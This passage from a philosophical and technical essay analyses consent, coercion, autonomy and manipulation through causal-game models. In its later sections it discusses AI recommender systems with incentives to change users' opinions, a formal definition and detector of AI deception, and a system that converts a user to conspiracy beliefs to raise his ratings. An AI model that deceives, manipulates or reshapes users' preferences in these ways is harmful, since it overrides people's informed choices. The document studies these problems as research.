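Philosophers have worked out many of the conditions for valid consent in medical ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as a transaction in which one person agrees to let another do something to them, under a certain description. The consent is valid if the person is informed, is capable of deciding and agrees voluntarily. Valid consent permits an action that would otherwise wrong them. A capable adult can therefore refuse a treatment that every doctor recommends, even if they have agreed to it several times before.

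In an influential 1986 account, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp define informed consent as "autonomous authorisation", in which a patient understands the proposal, is free from control by others and intentionally authorises somebody to carry it out. Going along with a suggestion is not enough. They distinguish this from a second, institutional sense, in which a hospital has informed consent once the paperwork satisfies its rules. *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent* defends autonomous authorisation as the basic meaning.

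Philosophers disagree about how much patients need to understand. Suppose a doctor explains a treatment clearly and the patient doesn't bother to listen. Some philosophers think the consent is still valid, because the patient had a fair opportunity to understand. Others say that a doctor who notices the misunderstanding should at least try again.

Nobody can tell a patient everything, so courts have used three standards for what to disclose: what professionals usually mention, what a reasonable person would find relevant, or what this particular patient would find relevant. The third standard clearly requires disclosing the adviser's policy, since every patient who learns of it refuses. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) argues for this kind of disclosure when AI systems diagnose patients in sub-Saharan Africa, so that patients learn that a computer system analysed their data,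 that it relies on patterns in past data and that they can ask a human to review the result.

Refusing requires much less than agreeing. Suppose a patient turns down a safe and urgent operation because of a simple misunderstanding, and there is no time to correct it. The refusal is uninformed, but medical practice still forbids doctors to operate by force.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Most recent work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, his account has roughly six conditions. The coercer wants to stop someone from doing something and communicates a claim to them. The claim is that the coercer will make them regret doing it. The person finds the claim credible and doesn't do the thing, partly to avoid the consequence.

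The last condition means that a threat works through the victim's decision. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) likewise notes that coercion leaves the victim's ability to decide intact and relies on the victim rationally choosing the only acceptable option left. Coerced people can therefore be very responsive to the terms they face, so such responsiveness can't be sufficient for consent.

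Offers also work through decisions. A robber and a company that sells a life-saving drug could both make you choose between your money and your life. The usual way to distinguish them is to ask whether refusing leaves you worse off than a baseline, as it does with the robber but not with the company.

The adviser example shows why a model of behaviour can't supply the baseline. Suppose the adviser openly recommends the treatment to everybody, so that accepting is worth −4 on average, and then attaches a condition.

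| | Accept | Decline | Gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who decline lose other care worth 6 | −4 | −6 | 2 |
| Patients who accept receive new care worth 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first version looks like a threat and the second like an offer, but everybody accepts in both. The payoffs in the two versions differ by exactly 6 throughout, and adding the same amount to all of a person's payoffs never changes which option is best for them. A causal game therefore predicts the same behaviour in both, and the modeller has to add the baseline separately.

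Choosing a baseline can be difficult. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to spare him the next beating if he performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, and a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat each other. Where the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the victim would prefer. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard later account, always uses a moral baseline. He considers a proposal coercive if refusing would leave someone worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in.

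David Zimmerman suggests comparing the proposal with the situation the person would be in if the proposer had not interfered. Suppose an employer prevents someone stranded on an island from building a boat, then offers them a tiny wage. The wage is better than nothing but worse than leaving, so Zimmerman considers the offer coercive. A causal game could calculate this baseline by removing the interference and solving the game again, but it could not calculate Wertheimer's baseline, which depends on what people owe each other. A model fitted to past behaviour has only the predictive baseline, which would class the slave owner's proposal as a generous offer.

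### Deception about deal-breakers

Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, imagines letting someone dye his hair chestnut brown, but the dye turns out to be pink. He gave permission only for brown dye, so he did not consent to what happened. The pink colour was a "deal-breaker", a feature that makes someone unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead. Some lies do not conceal a deal-breaker. For example, a man might pretend to like a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation that eventually leads to sex. If knowing that he was pretending would have made no difference to her willingness to have sex, the lie does not invalidate her consent.

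Dougherty concludes that deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong whenever the lie conceals a deal-breaker, even one as ordinary as a job. Other philosophers dispute this, partly because many people regard such lies as minor.

*Deception and Consent*, a later survey by Dougherty, divides theories of how deception affects consent into two groups. "Duty-first" theories start with the duties of the person who seeks consent, such as a doctor's duty to disclose risks, and hold that breaching one of them makes the consent invalid. "Awareness-first" theories start with what the consenting person needs to know. They imply that an innocent mistake can invalidate consent as thoroughly as a lie can, which many people find hard to accept. Duty-first theories avoid this implication but have to explain which duties matter enough for a breach to invalidate consent.

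The adviser's patients in the second town do not validly consent under either approach. They believe that the treatment suits them, which is false for 70% of them, and they believe it because the adviser deliberately exploits what a recommendation used to mean.

### Is consent a state of mind or something people do?

Philosophers also disagree about what consent is. Alexander (2014) argues in *The Ontology of Consent* that it is a state of mind in which a person waives their objection to an act. In his view, saying yes is only evidence of consent, though that evidence affects how much blame others deserve if they go ahead.

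Dougherty thinks consent always requires some public behaviour, and communication when the stakes are high. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, reply that consent, unlike a promise, does not require communication. In one of their examples, Jane wants Jim to come to her party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken tells Jim he isn't welcome, but Jim comes anyway. If Jane's state of mind determines whether she consents, Jim has not wronged her. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, answers that Jane did express her decision publicly, by telling Ken, so the case doesn't refute his view.

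In *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, Keiser (2022) argues that both sides are partly right. Acting against someone's wishes can wrong them whatever they said. Acting without any sign of their wishes can also wrong them, because it exposes them to the risk of something they don't want. Attitudes and behaviour can therefore each make an act permissible, depending on the context.

Whether consent is purely a matter of behaviour matters for modelling because a record of past cases usually contains only behaviour. Keiser notes that few philosophers hold a purely behavioural view, under which a fixed-policy model with a variable for "said yes" would come close to representing consent. A yes given under threat would still be invalid.

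Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, applies these ideas to the design of software that acts for people. If such a program posts a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends, it affects the friends too, so it should make sure that they consent. Singh combines the two views of consent by requiring an observable communication, the right state of mind and a suitable social context. The communication must be free of coercion, and the consenting person must be mentally fit, pay attention and have true and complete beliefs about what matters. The other party must neither mislead nor dominate them.

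Singh complains that AI research had used consent only as a label, with no way to represent or reason about it. Most writing on consent is also retrospective, since courts ask whether somebody consented to a past act. An autonomous system has to determine before it acts whether consent would be valid, so it needs a model it can use to work this out.

### Consent in a causal game

Keiser takes it as common ground that consent responds to the consenting person's reasons and partly determines what others may do. Both features have natural counterparts in a causal game.

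A real option to refuse requires an arrow from the patient's decision to the treatment, and declining must prevent it:

$$\Pr(\text{treated} \mid do(\text{decision} = \text{decline})) = 0.$$

Here *do* means that someone sets the decision by intervention. In the third town, where orderlies treat everyone, the probability is 1 instead of 0.

To represent a patient's understanding, a model needs arrows into the patient's decision from the facts that matter. An arrow shows only that a fact is available to the patient, which would satisfy philosophers who think consent requires only a fair opportunity to understand. To represent a patient who doesn't grasp the fact, the modeller needs another variable for what the patient believes. The patient must also know the adviser's policy when choosing a decision rule, because the meaning of a recommendation depends on that policy.

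The third condition is that the patient's rule would change if the terms changed. The mechanised graph represents this dependence with arrows into the rule from the patient's payoffs and the adviser's policy. Finally, establishing the absence of coercion requires comparing the patient's payoff from declining with a baseline from outside the game.

This translation is only illustrative. Hammond and colleagues list blame, intention, harm and manipulation, but not consent, among the concepts that researchers have defined with related causal models. The nearest formal work uses other tools or addresses other questions. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines coercion in terms of people's capabilities. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) examines which options a society should consent to, given its members' attitudes. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) proposes a scheme for authorising decisions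 that affect several agents, but reports that no act of authorisation was observed in its experiment.

How much of the translation a fixed-policy model preserves depends on how far the modeller simplifies. The modeller can hold the patient's rule fixed but keep the decision as a variable. The folding formula simplifies further by averaging over the possible decisions, which removes that variable.

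| Condition | In a causal game | Rule fixed, decision kept | Decision averaged away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option to refuse | Arrow from decision to treatment | Remains | Disappears |
| Understanding | Arrows from relevant facts to the decision, and from the adviser's policy to the patient's rule | Only the arrows from facts remain | Disappears |
| Response to terms | Arrows from payoffs and the adviser's policy to the patient's rule | Disappears | Disappears |
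| No coercion | Payoff from declining, compared with a baseline | Remains only if the modeller keeps the patient's payoffs and adds a baseline | Disappears |

If the modeller keeps the decision, the model can distinguish the third town from the other two, because declining makes no difference there. It still can't distinguish the first town from the second, because the patients follow the same rule in both. Those two towns differ in whether the patients would keep that rule if they knew how the adviser decides.

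### The acceptance gap

A causal game can pose that question directly, by comparing acceptance when the adviser's policy is secret with acceptance when patients know it:

$$\text{gap} = \Pr\nolimits_{\text{post-policy}}(\text{accept}) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{pre-policy}}(\text{accept}).$$

When the adviser recommends the treatment to everyone, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1, so all the agreement depends on ignorance. Under the honest policy, the gap is 0.

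The adviser also knows whether the treatment suits each patient. For a second test, suppose each patient learns this too before deciding. This adds an arrow from suitability to the decision in the graph.

| Adviser recommends the treatment to | Patients learn nothing new | Patients learn the policy | Patients learn whether it suits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those it suits | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
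| Those it suits and 20% of the rest | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Everybody | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |

In the middle row, the gap for the policy is 0 because the treatment is still more likely than not to suit the people advised to take it. But 14% of all patients accept a treatment they would refuse if they knew their own case. One can argue that these patients knowingly took a risk, but it is harder to excuse the adviser, who recommended the treatment knowing it would harm them. A single gap can therefore be 0 despite deception, so the test has to cover each important fact that the adviser knows and the patient doesn't.

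The last row also shows that announcing a bad policy doesn't repair it. Once patients know that the adviser recommends the treatment to everybody, the 30% who would benefit refuse it too.

Total acceptance can also hide changes in opposite directions. If a tenth of patients would stop accepting once they learned some fact and another tenth would start, total acceptance would stay the same, even though the first group's agreement depended on ignorance. It is better to count the patients who say yes but would say no if they knew the fact. Those who would switch from no to yes don't need to be counted in the same way, because an uninformed refusal still binds the doctor.

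A gap of 0 doesn't prove that consent is valid. A robbery victim may know everything relevant and still hand over the money.

### Could the model include a variable for agreement?

An engineer might object that none of this requires a causal game, because the planner could add a variable called "agreed", learn to predict it accurately and act only if it is true.

This would rule out the third town, but "agreed" stops being a reliable sign that the treatment suits someone once the planner tries to obtain agreement. Under the honest policy, the treatment suits everybody who agrees. If the adviser secretly recommends it to everybody, it suits only 30% of those who agree, and a planner that maximises "agreed" in a fixed-policy model will choose that policy.

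A version of this problem already exists on websites. Under notice and choice, a common approach to privacy, a company must disclose what it does with people's data and ask them to accept. Singh reports that people accept whatever terms appear, because the terms are complicated and people have no power to negotiate them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) says that cookie banners have made clicking "accept" a habit, and predicts the same will happen if AI agents ask for permission at every step. It suggests that an agent ask only when it departs from what its user would expect, but doesn't specify how large the departure should be.

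*Anumati* (2026) points out that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model law, a contract made by software acting as someone's electronic agent binds that person even if they don't know about it. This may count as consent in the institutional sense, but it isn't autonomous authorisation.

The engineer could replace the variable with a better one, such as "would agree after learning the adviser's policy". To predict it, the planner needs a responsive model, one that represents how patients would react to that knowledge. The planner can't learn this from a record in which the policy never changed, for the same reason that it can't tell from that record which patients weigh advice and which comply by habit.

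### Does it matter what people would have said?

Another objection is that the patients in the second town actually said yes, and what they would have said in other circumstances is irrelevant. Philosophers have good reasons to be wary of hypothetical consent. Some countries take organs from people who died without opting out, and defend this as "presumed consent". Critics call it a fiction, because no one actually agreed. If hypothetical consent can't replace actual consent, it seems odd that a hypothetical refusal could cancel consent that patients actually gave.

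But the acceptance-gap test uses the hypothetical question differently, to help establish what the actual consent covered. Dougherty's refusal of pink dye shows that his permission was for brown dye. Similarly, the patients agreed to a treatment that an honest adviser had selected for them.

A lawsuit in Florida relied on this kind of reasoning. Ana Margarita Martinez married a man she believed was a fellow Cuban dissident, but he was a spy for the Cuban government. She sued Cuba, arguing in part that the fraud had invalidated her consent to sex. Her lawyer said, "She would not have given her consent, had she known." A court awarded her millions of dollars, but Cuba didn't contest the case, so the award is weak evidence that the argument was sound.

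The objection does show that the test can produce false alarms. In an example from Dougherty's survey, Jones leases a car to Smith and misleads her about the lowest price he would accept. Say he would take £200 but claims he needs £250, and she pays it. She would have refused if she had known, so the gap is positive. Yet most people regard this as ordinary bargaining and the agreement as valid. Law, professional codes and convention give doctors duties to disclose that people haggling over a car do not have. A gap shows that someone's agreement depends on ignorance, but deciding whether the ignorance invalidates the agreement requires a theory of those duties.

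### People who would agree on any terms

The third condition, that the person's rule would change if the terms did, is the part of the translation most open to objection. Suppose one patient has a severe form of the illness and would gain 100 from a suitable treatment instead of 10. Even if the adviser recommends the treatment to everybody, accepting is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 = 23. This patient accepts whether or not the adviser is honest, and there is no reason to doubt the consent. The patient's rule would still change if the treatment became dangerous enough, so the condition holds for some changes in the terms but not for a change in the adviser's policy.

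Refusals provide a more extreme case. Some Jehovah's Witnesses would refuse a blood transfusion however much it helped them and however honestly the doctor described it. No change in the medical terms would alter their rule, yet their refusal is the standard example of a choice that doctors must respect. Their rule depends on their faith. What seems to matter, then, is whether a person's rule depends on their own values, and a response to changed terms is only the usual evidence of this. In a causal game, the arrow to look for runs from the patient's payoffs to the patient's rule. (If the planner has shaped those values, the arrow offers less reassurance.)

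A patient may also ask to hear no details and leave the choice to the doctor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a waiver is fairly easy to accept if the patient can take it back at any time, although bioethicists usually oppose blanket permission for whatever the doctor thinks best. A modeller could represent the waiver as an earlier decision, followed by a continuing option to withdraw it. The patient's later acceptance would then not depend on what the doctor proposes, but it would follow from a choice the patient made for their own reasons.

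Patients who comply purely by habit are harder to classify. They accept the treatment even after hearing that the adviser recommends it to everybody, so the acceptance gap is 0, and they lose 4 each on average. They have consented if consent requires only a fair opportunity to understand and refuse, but probably not if it requires autonomous authorisation, because they never used what they heard to make a choice. A fixed-policy model represents every patient as complying by habit, including those who would have refused.

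## What does such a model miss about autonomy and manipulation?

Consent concerns a single transaction. People can also lose control of their choices over time, without anyone asking them to agree to anything. For example, an adviser might gradually change what they want until they request the treatment themselves.

Suppose an adviser wants more people to take a vaccine. At first, 20% of people understand what the vaccine does, and only they take it. The adviser could send a leaflet that raises the share who understand the vaccine to 60%, all of whom then take it. Or the adviser could phone everyone and make half of them feel guilty about letting it down, including half of those who don't understand the vaccine. Everyone who understands the vaccine or feels guilty takes it, so uptake is also 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

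Write *a* for the adviser's campaign, *i* for what a person knows, *w* for what they want or feel, and *r* for the way they turn the two into a choice *b*. Then

$$\pi_{\text{other}}(b \mid a) = \sum_{i,\,w} P(i, w \mid a)\; r(b \mid i, w).$$

The leaflet changes *i*, and the telephone calls change *w*. A campaign could also change *r* by making people doubt their own judgement and defer to the adviser. A fixed-policy model that averages over *i*, *w* and *r* keeps only the left-hand side, which is 0.6 for both campaigns.

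Now suppose a new strain makes the vaccine useless, and people find out. Those who took the vaccine because they understood it stop, so uptake after the leaflet falls to 0. The half who feel guilty carry on, so uptake after the telephone calls falls only to 0.5. A modeller could predict this by keeping *i* and *w* as separate variables, even with everyone's policy held fixed. But explaining why one of the routes is objectionable would still require an account of autonomy.

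### What is it to govern yourself?

Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy but disagree about why, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002). Harry Frankfurt explains the threat in terms of people's desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving, so an addict who gives in acts against their own will. On this account, an addict who is happy to be addicted acts autonomously, even if the craving is irresistible. Gary Watson replaces desires about desires with judgements about what is worth doing.

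To apply an account of this kind, a model needs one variable for the person's motive and another for their attitude to it. Behaviour won't reveal the attitude, because the willing and the unwilling addict may take the drug equally often.

Endorsement accounts face two objections. If a desire counts as mine only because I endorse it, the endorsement seems to need endorsing too, and so on without end. The adviser could also manipulate the endorsement along with the desire, so that people feel guilty and think they ought to. Gerald Dworkin therefore required "procedural independence", meaning that the reflection behind the endorsement must be free of manipulation and deception. Given this condition, it would be circular to define manipulation as whatever undermines autonomy. For John Christman and Alfred Mele, autonomy depends partly on how the person came to have the attitude, so a model would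 need to include some of that history.

Other philosophers require that a person's motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons. People who take a useless vaccine out of guilt fail this test. A variant requires only that people can revise their motives in light of their own beliefs and desires. Someone who refuses the vaccine because of a forged study can pass the variant, since they may be reasoning well from a false premise, even though they are out of touch with the actual reasons. Someone whose upbringing left them unable to question their own attitudes fails both. A causal game represents responsiveness as arrows into a person's decision rule, but the arrows don't determine how wide a range is enough.

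Incompatibilists hold that people don't govern themselves if events beyond their control determine what they do. If they are right, and such events determine everyone's choices, people who get the leaflet are no more autonomous than people who get the telephone calls.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), adds conditions about a person's circumstances. An autonomous person needs suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. In one of his examples, a man has fallen into a pit and can't climb out. He has enough food, and can choose when to eat and sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. Nobody interferes with these choices, but they are all trivial.

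On Raz's account, autonomy depends on having an adequate range of options, including options that nobody takes. Suppose every patient picks the same one of five treatments and the adviser withdraws the other four. A model fitted to past choices predicts that patients will choose as before. They may still have lost autonomy if one treatment isn't an adequate range.

Independence is more controversial. Some philosophers deny that people remain autonomous when they freely choose a life under somebody else's command, for example in a strict religious order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) objects that this view risks reserving autonomy for ways of life the theorist finds acceptable.

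### The kind master

Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), argues that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master leaves the slave alone but could interfere at any time with impunity, so the slave does everything by the master's permission. In Pettit's view, a person is free only if their options stay open whatever they want and whatever others want them to do.

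An argument supports each part of this condition. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if freedom meant only that nobody blocks what you want, a prisoner could become free by learning to want to stay in the cell. Pettit added that if freedom meant only that nobody in fact blocks you, the prisoner could become free by charming the warder into unlocking the door.

A model that holds the master's policy fixed contains a probability of interference of 0. A free person's neighbours don't interfere either, so the slave and the free person have identical tables. A responsive model can make the same mistake. If it solves the game with a master who likes the slave, it also predicts no interference. To represent the difference, a modeller has to change the master's payoffs and then check whether the slave still gets what the slave chooses:

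$$\Pr(\text{chosen option available} \mid do(\Theta_{\text{master}} = \text{hostile})).$$

For the slave this probability falls, and for someone whom the law protects it stays close to 1.

Thomas Simpson has objected that nobody is free on a strict reading of Pettit, because enough people could overpower anybody if they turned hostile together. Pettit's defenders can reply that only some changes of will matter. But the model can't supply a way to tell which ones, just as it couldn't supply the baseline that separates a threat from an offer.

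P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) is about attitudes rather than power. In ordinary dealings with other people, we argue with them, feel grateful or resentful, and expect them to explain themselves. We can also take an "objective" attitude and see a person as somebody to manage, treat or train. Strawson doesn't condemn this attitude, which he thinks everybody takes sometimes, for reasons of policy or to escape the strain of involvement.

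A clinic that estimates how many patients will miss their appointments takes the objective attitude, and a fixed-policy model suits it well. An insurer that works out its customers' best responses in order to exploit them is also managing them, but with a more sophisticated model. Whether the adviser engages with patients depends largely on its own policy, and on whether a patient's reasons can change its recommendations or its goals. A model of the patient alone, however detailed, leaves these out.

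### The unseen intervener

Several of these accounts depend on what people would have done in other circumstances. *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) tests that approach with a thought experiment. In the usual version, Black wants Jones to kill someone and can control Jones's brain. If Jones showed any sign of deciding against it, Black would make him decide to kill. But Jones decides to kill for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have chosen otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible. Frankfurt concludes that conditions can make a choice inevitable without helping to bring it about.

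Suppose a patient accepts a good treatment for sensible reasons, but a hidden device would have changed the patient's mind at the first sign of refusal. The patient would then accept however bad the terms were, just like someone who complies by habit. A test that checks only whether acceptance depends on the terms therefore gives the wrong answer about how the patient reached this decision.

The standard repair, from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, is to test the process that actually produced the choice. In a causal model, this means keeping the device switched off, as it actually was, while changing the terms:

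$$\Pr(\text{accept} \mid do(\text{terms} = \text{bad}),\, do(\text{device} = \text{off})) = 0.$$

Fixing this requires a separate variable for the device. If the modeller has merged the patient and the device into one rule ("accept, whatever the terms"), no intervention on the model can separate the two.

The case also shows a gap in the test for whether a patient has a real option to refuse. The test sets the patient's decision to "decline" and checks that no treatment follows. This patient passes because setting the decision by intervention overrides the device. The test should also change the patient's *preferences* and check whether refusal follows. Here it would not, because the device would prevent it.

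| Account | Verdict on the patient | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Autonomous | The patient acts on a motive they endorse |
| Responsiveness of patient and device together | Not autonomous | Acceptance follows whatever the terms |
| Responsiveness of the process that produced the choice | Autonomous | With the device off, bad terms lead to refusal |
| Adequate options (Raz) | Not autonomous | The patient could not have refused |
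| Options secure against others' will (Pettit) | Unfree | Refusal depends on the permission of whoever owns the device |

Frankfurt's argument is compatible with Raz's and Pettit's verdicts because it is about responsibility, and someone can be responsible for a choice while living under another person's power. The case refutes only the idea that what the whole system would have done shows whose reasons led to the choice. So a modeller who wants to protect autonomy has to decide whether the concern is how people reach their decisions or how much power others hold over them. While the device stays off, it matters only to the second concern.

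Philosophers still argue about whether Frankfurt's example works. One objection is that Jones keeps a small alternative, a "flicker", because he could have shown the sign that triggers the device. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* gives Frankfurt's reply, that such a sign comes before any decision and isn't a morally significant action. David Widerker and Robert Kane think the original example has other flaws, and *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offers a new example designed to avoid their objections.

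These examples need a device that could make someone perform an *action* they can't avoid. In *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, Alvarez argues that this is inconsistent with what it is to act. If so, the patient does keep an alternative, and whatever the device produced would not be the patient's decision. A modeller who agrees should draw the arrow from the device to the treatment, bypassing the decision.

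### Incentives to change people

The formal work on influence starts with the agent that exerts it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, ask when a system has a reason to control some variable *X*, such as a user's opinions, as a means to its goal. They draw the system's problem as a causal influence diagram, which is a causal game with one agent. Let *U* be the system's utility, and let *U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub>* be the utility it would get if *X* took the value it would have had under another decision *d*, while everything else followed from the actual decision. There is an "instrumental control incentive" on *X* if

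$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \quad\text{for every optimal policy } \pi^*.$$

In the paper's example, a system recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. To add some numbers, suppose neutral users click on 40% of apolitical posts and 30% of political ones. Seeing only political posts turns users into partisans, who click on 60% of political posts. The system therefore gets the most clicks by showing political posts, at a rate of 60%. If users saw those posts but kept the opinions they would have had after seeing only apolitical ones, the rate would be 30%. Half of the clicks depend on the change in opinion, so the system has an incentive to control users' opinions.

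Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to the utility. A designer needs to know the causal structure to check this, but none of the numbers. The test can't show how strong an incentive is, and it doesn't cover side effects. If the posts made users miserable and misery had no effect on clicks, the system would cause misery without having an incentive to.

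If the modeller averages over the user's opinions, the diagram has a single arrow from posts to clicks and no opinion variable to run the test on. A system that learns from clicks will still find that political posts earn 0.6, so treating the user as part of the environment hides the incentive from the designer without removing it.

An incentive to change people isn't always bad, since a good teacher has one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* mentions software that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more, which would be useless if it had no incentive to change what they believe. In the vaccine example, the adviser has a control incentive on understanding when it sends the leaflet and on guilt when it telephones. The diagram can show these two incentives separately, but it represents both in the same way.

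### When does a false belief count as deception?

Deception has the most developed definition of any form of influence. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed one for structural causal games in 2023. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) and build a program that checks for deception. Under this definition, an agent *S* deceives a target *T* about a proposition if *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision, *T* falsely believes the proposition, and *S* does not believe it.

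The definition refers only to behaviour, so it needs behavioural tests for belief and intention. *T* believes a proposition if *T* acts as though they had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently if they had observed it to be false. *S* intends an outcome if *S* would be content with a different policy provided that outcome were guaranteed anyway.

In their example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It either defends or retreats, and a target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

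In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only those who retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, compared with 1 by retreating and being attacked. When a weak signaller defends, the target doesn't attack. It would have done the same if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. By the behavioural test, then, the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong. If the target were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3, so it defends to prevent an attack. All the conditions for deception therefore hold, and the weak signaller deceives the target.

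Belief, in this definition, depends on how the target would use information it doesn't have. A fixed-policy model can't express this, because the target's rule is only "attack if the signaller retreats". The rule doesn't specify what the target would do if it saw the signaller's type, which it never does.

An adviser who recommends a treatment to every patient, and hides this, deceives the patients it doesn't suit. These patients accept it as if they knew it suited them, but would decline if they knew it didn't. The adviser only wants them to accept, and would be just as content to recommend honestly if everyone were going to accept anyway.

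The target in the war game knows that one defender in ten is weak, and sensibly bets against facing one. The definition says the target has a false belief, which is a strange description of someone who has judged the odds correctly. Similarly, patients who know that the adviser also recommends the treatment to 20% of the people it doesn't suit are accepting a gamble, but the definition counts those who lose it as deceived.

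It also misses some lies. Suppose a doctor exaggerates the dangers of a blood transfusion to a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one anyway. The patient believes the lie, but this belief doesn't affect the decision, so the behavioural test detects no belief and therefore no deception.

Cutting off all influence would be too blunt a way to prevent deception. In a second game from Sahbane and colleagues, an agent could earn utility only by influencing the other agent's decision. When they removed that influence from its training, the agent could not learn even to report the truth.

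### What makes influence manipulative?

Deception acts on people's beliefs, so knowing whether an influence works through beliefs or preferences isn't enough to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which describe it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

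The idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine it, but not the many manipulators who depend on their victims' reasoning. A politician who slips biblical phrases into speeches to appear devout needs voters to draw that inference. The idea that manipulation is hidden influence doesn't fit nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which are hard to miss. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) adds that people often accept what others tell them without conscious reasoning, though testimony is hardly ever manipulation. Patients often accept what an honest doctor tells them in this way.

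On the trickery account, a manipulator tries to get someone to violate what the manipulator regards as the norms for belief, desire or emotion, for example by making them feel more guilt than they should. This account covers many cases that the others miss, although *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that it also fails.

Michael Klenk has proposed that manipulation is *careless* influence. A manipulator picks a method because it works and doesn't care whether it shows the other person any reasons. A planner whose fixed-policy model gives only a predicted uptake for the leaflet and for the telephone calls will pick whichever scores higher. Even if it picks the leaflet, it does so without regard to whether the leaflet informs anybody. If Klenk is right, choosing this way is manipulative, whatever the message. That may be too strict, since it would condemn an accurate leaflet because of how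 the planner chose it.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might use and how hard each is to measure, but they don't settle on one definition. Suppose a system that recommends videos earns reward from watch time, and it leads users into a long series that they keep watching only because they have already spent hours on it.

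- **Incentive.** Longer viewing increases the system's reward. But a system can have an incentive and never act on it, and one that behaves randomly could manipulate people by accident.
- **Intent.** The system acts as if it planned the effect, for instance by switching methods when one stops working. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this.
- **Covertness.** Users don't realise how the system is influencing them. It is unclear what they would need to know, since even its designers don't fully understand it.
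- **Harm.** Users end up worse off than they would have been otherwise. This requires a view of what "otherwise" means, such as no recommendations or a competitor's, and of which changes in a person are bad.

The paper argues that manipulation probably has to be covert, because people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. Nagging is a counterexample. Someone who gives in to it knows exactly what is happening and doesn't welcome it, but still has acceptable alternatives, so "coerced" seems the wrong word.

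Recent studies of language models have had to decide which kinds of influence count as manipulative or unacceptable. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) models a sender who tries to raise a receiver's belief over several messages. Because this measures only how effective the persuasion is, not whether the process is acceptable, the paper adds a list of unacceptable strategies, including threats, impersonating an authority and inventing evidence. *CogManip* (2026) sorts manipulation into 15 strategies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny.

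All three add information about how a person was influenced, which a success rate leaves out. But a list of strategies can miss manipulation that uses only the truth. If I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about some real recent crashes. Telling whether this informs or frightens you requires knowing how you would respond to the rest of the facts, such as how many flights landed safely.

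*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) extends these distinctions to influence between AI agents. It defines persuasion as giving a target information, arguments or framings that the target uses in its reasoning, so that it comes to prefer the requested action. This definition works if the target's preferences are a fixed standard, but influence can change those preferences too.

### When influence changes what people want

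Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study that problem with an extended model of decision-making. At each step *t*, a person has a "cognitive state" θ<sub>*t*</sub>, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions and determines how they evaluate what happens. The system's action *a<sub>t</sub>* can change both the world and the person:

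$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and rates the first showing at −100. But that showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100. After three showings his total is +100, and it keeps rising. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he rates it at each moment, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

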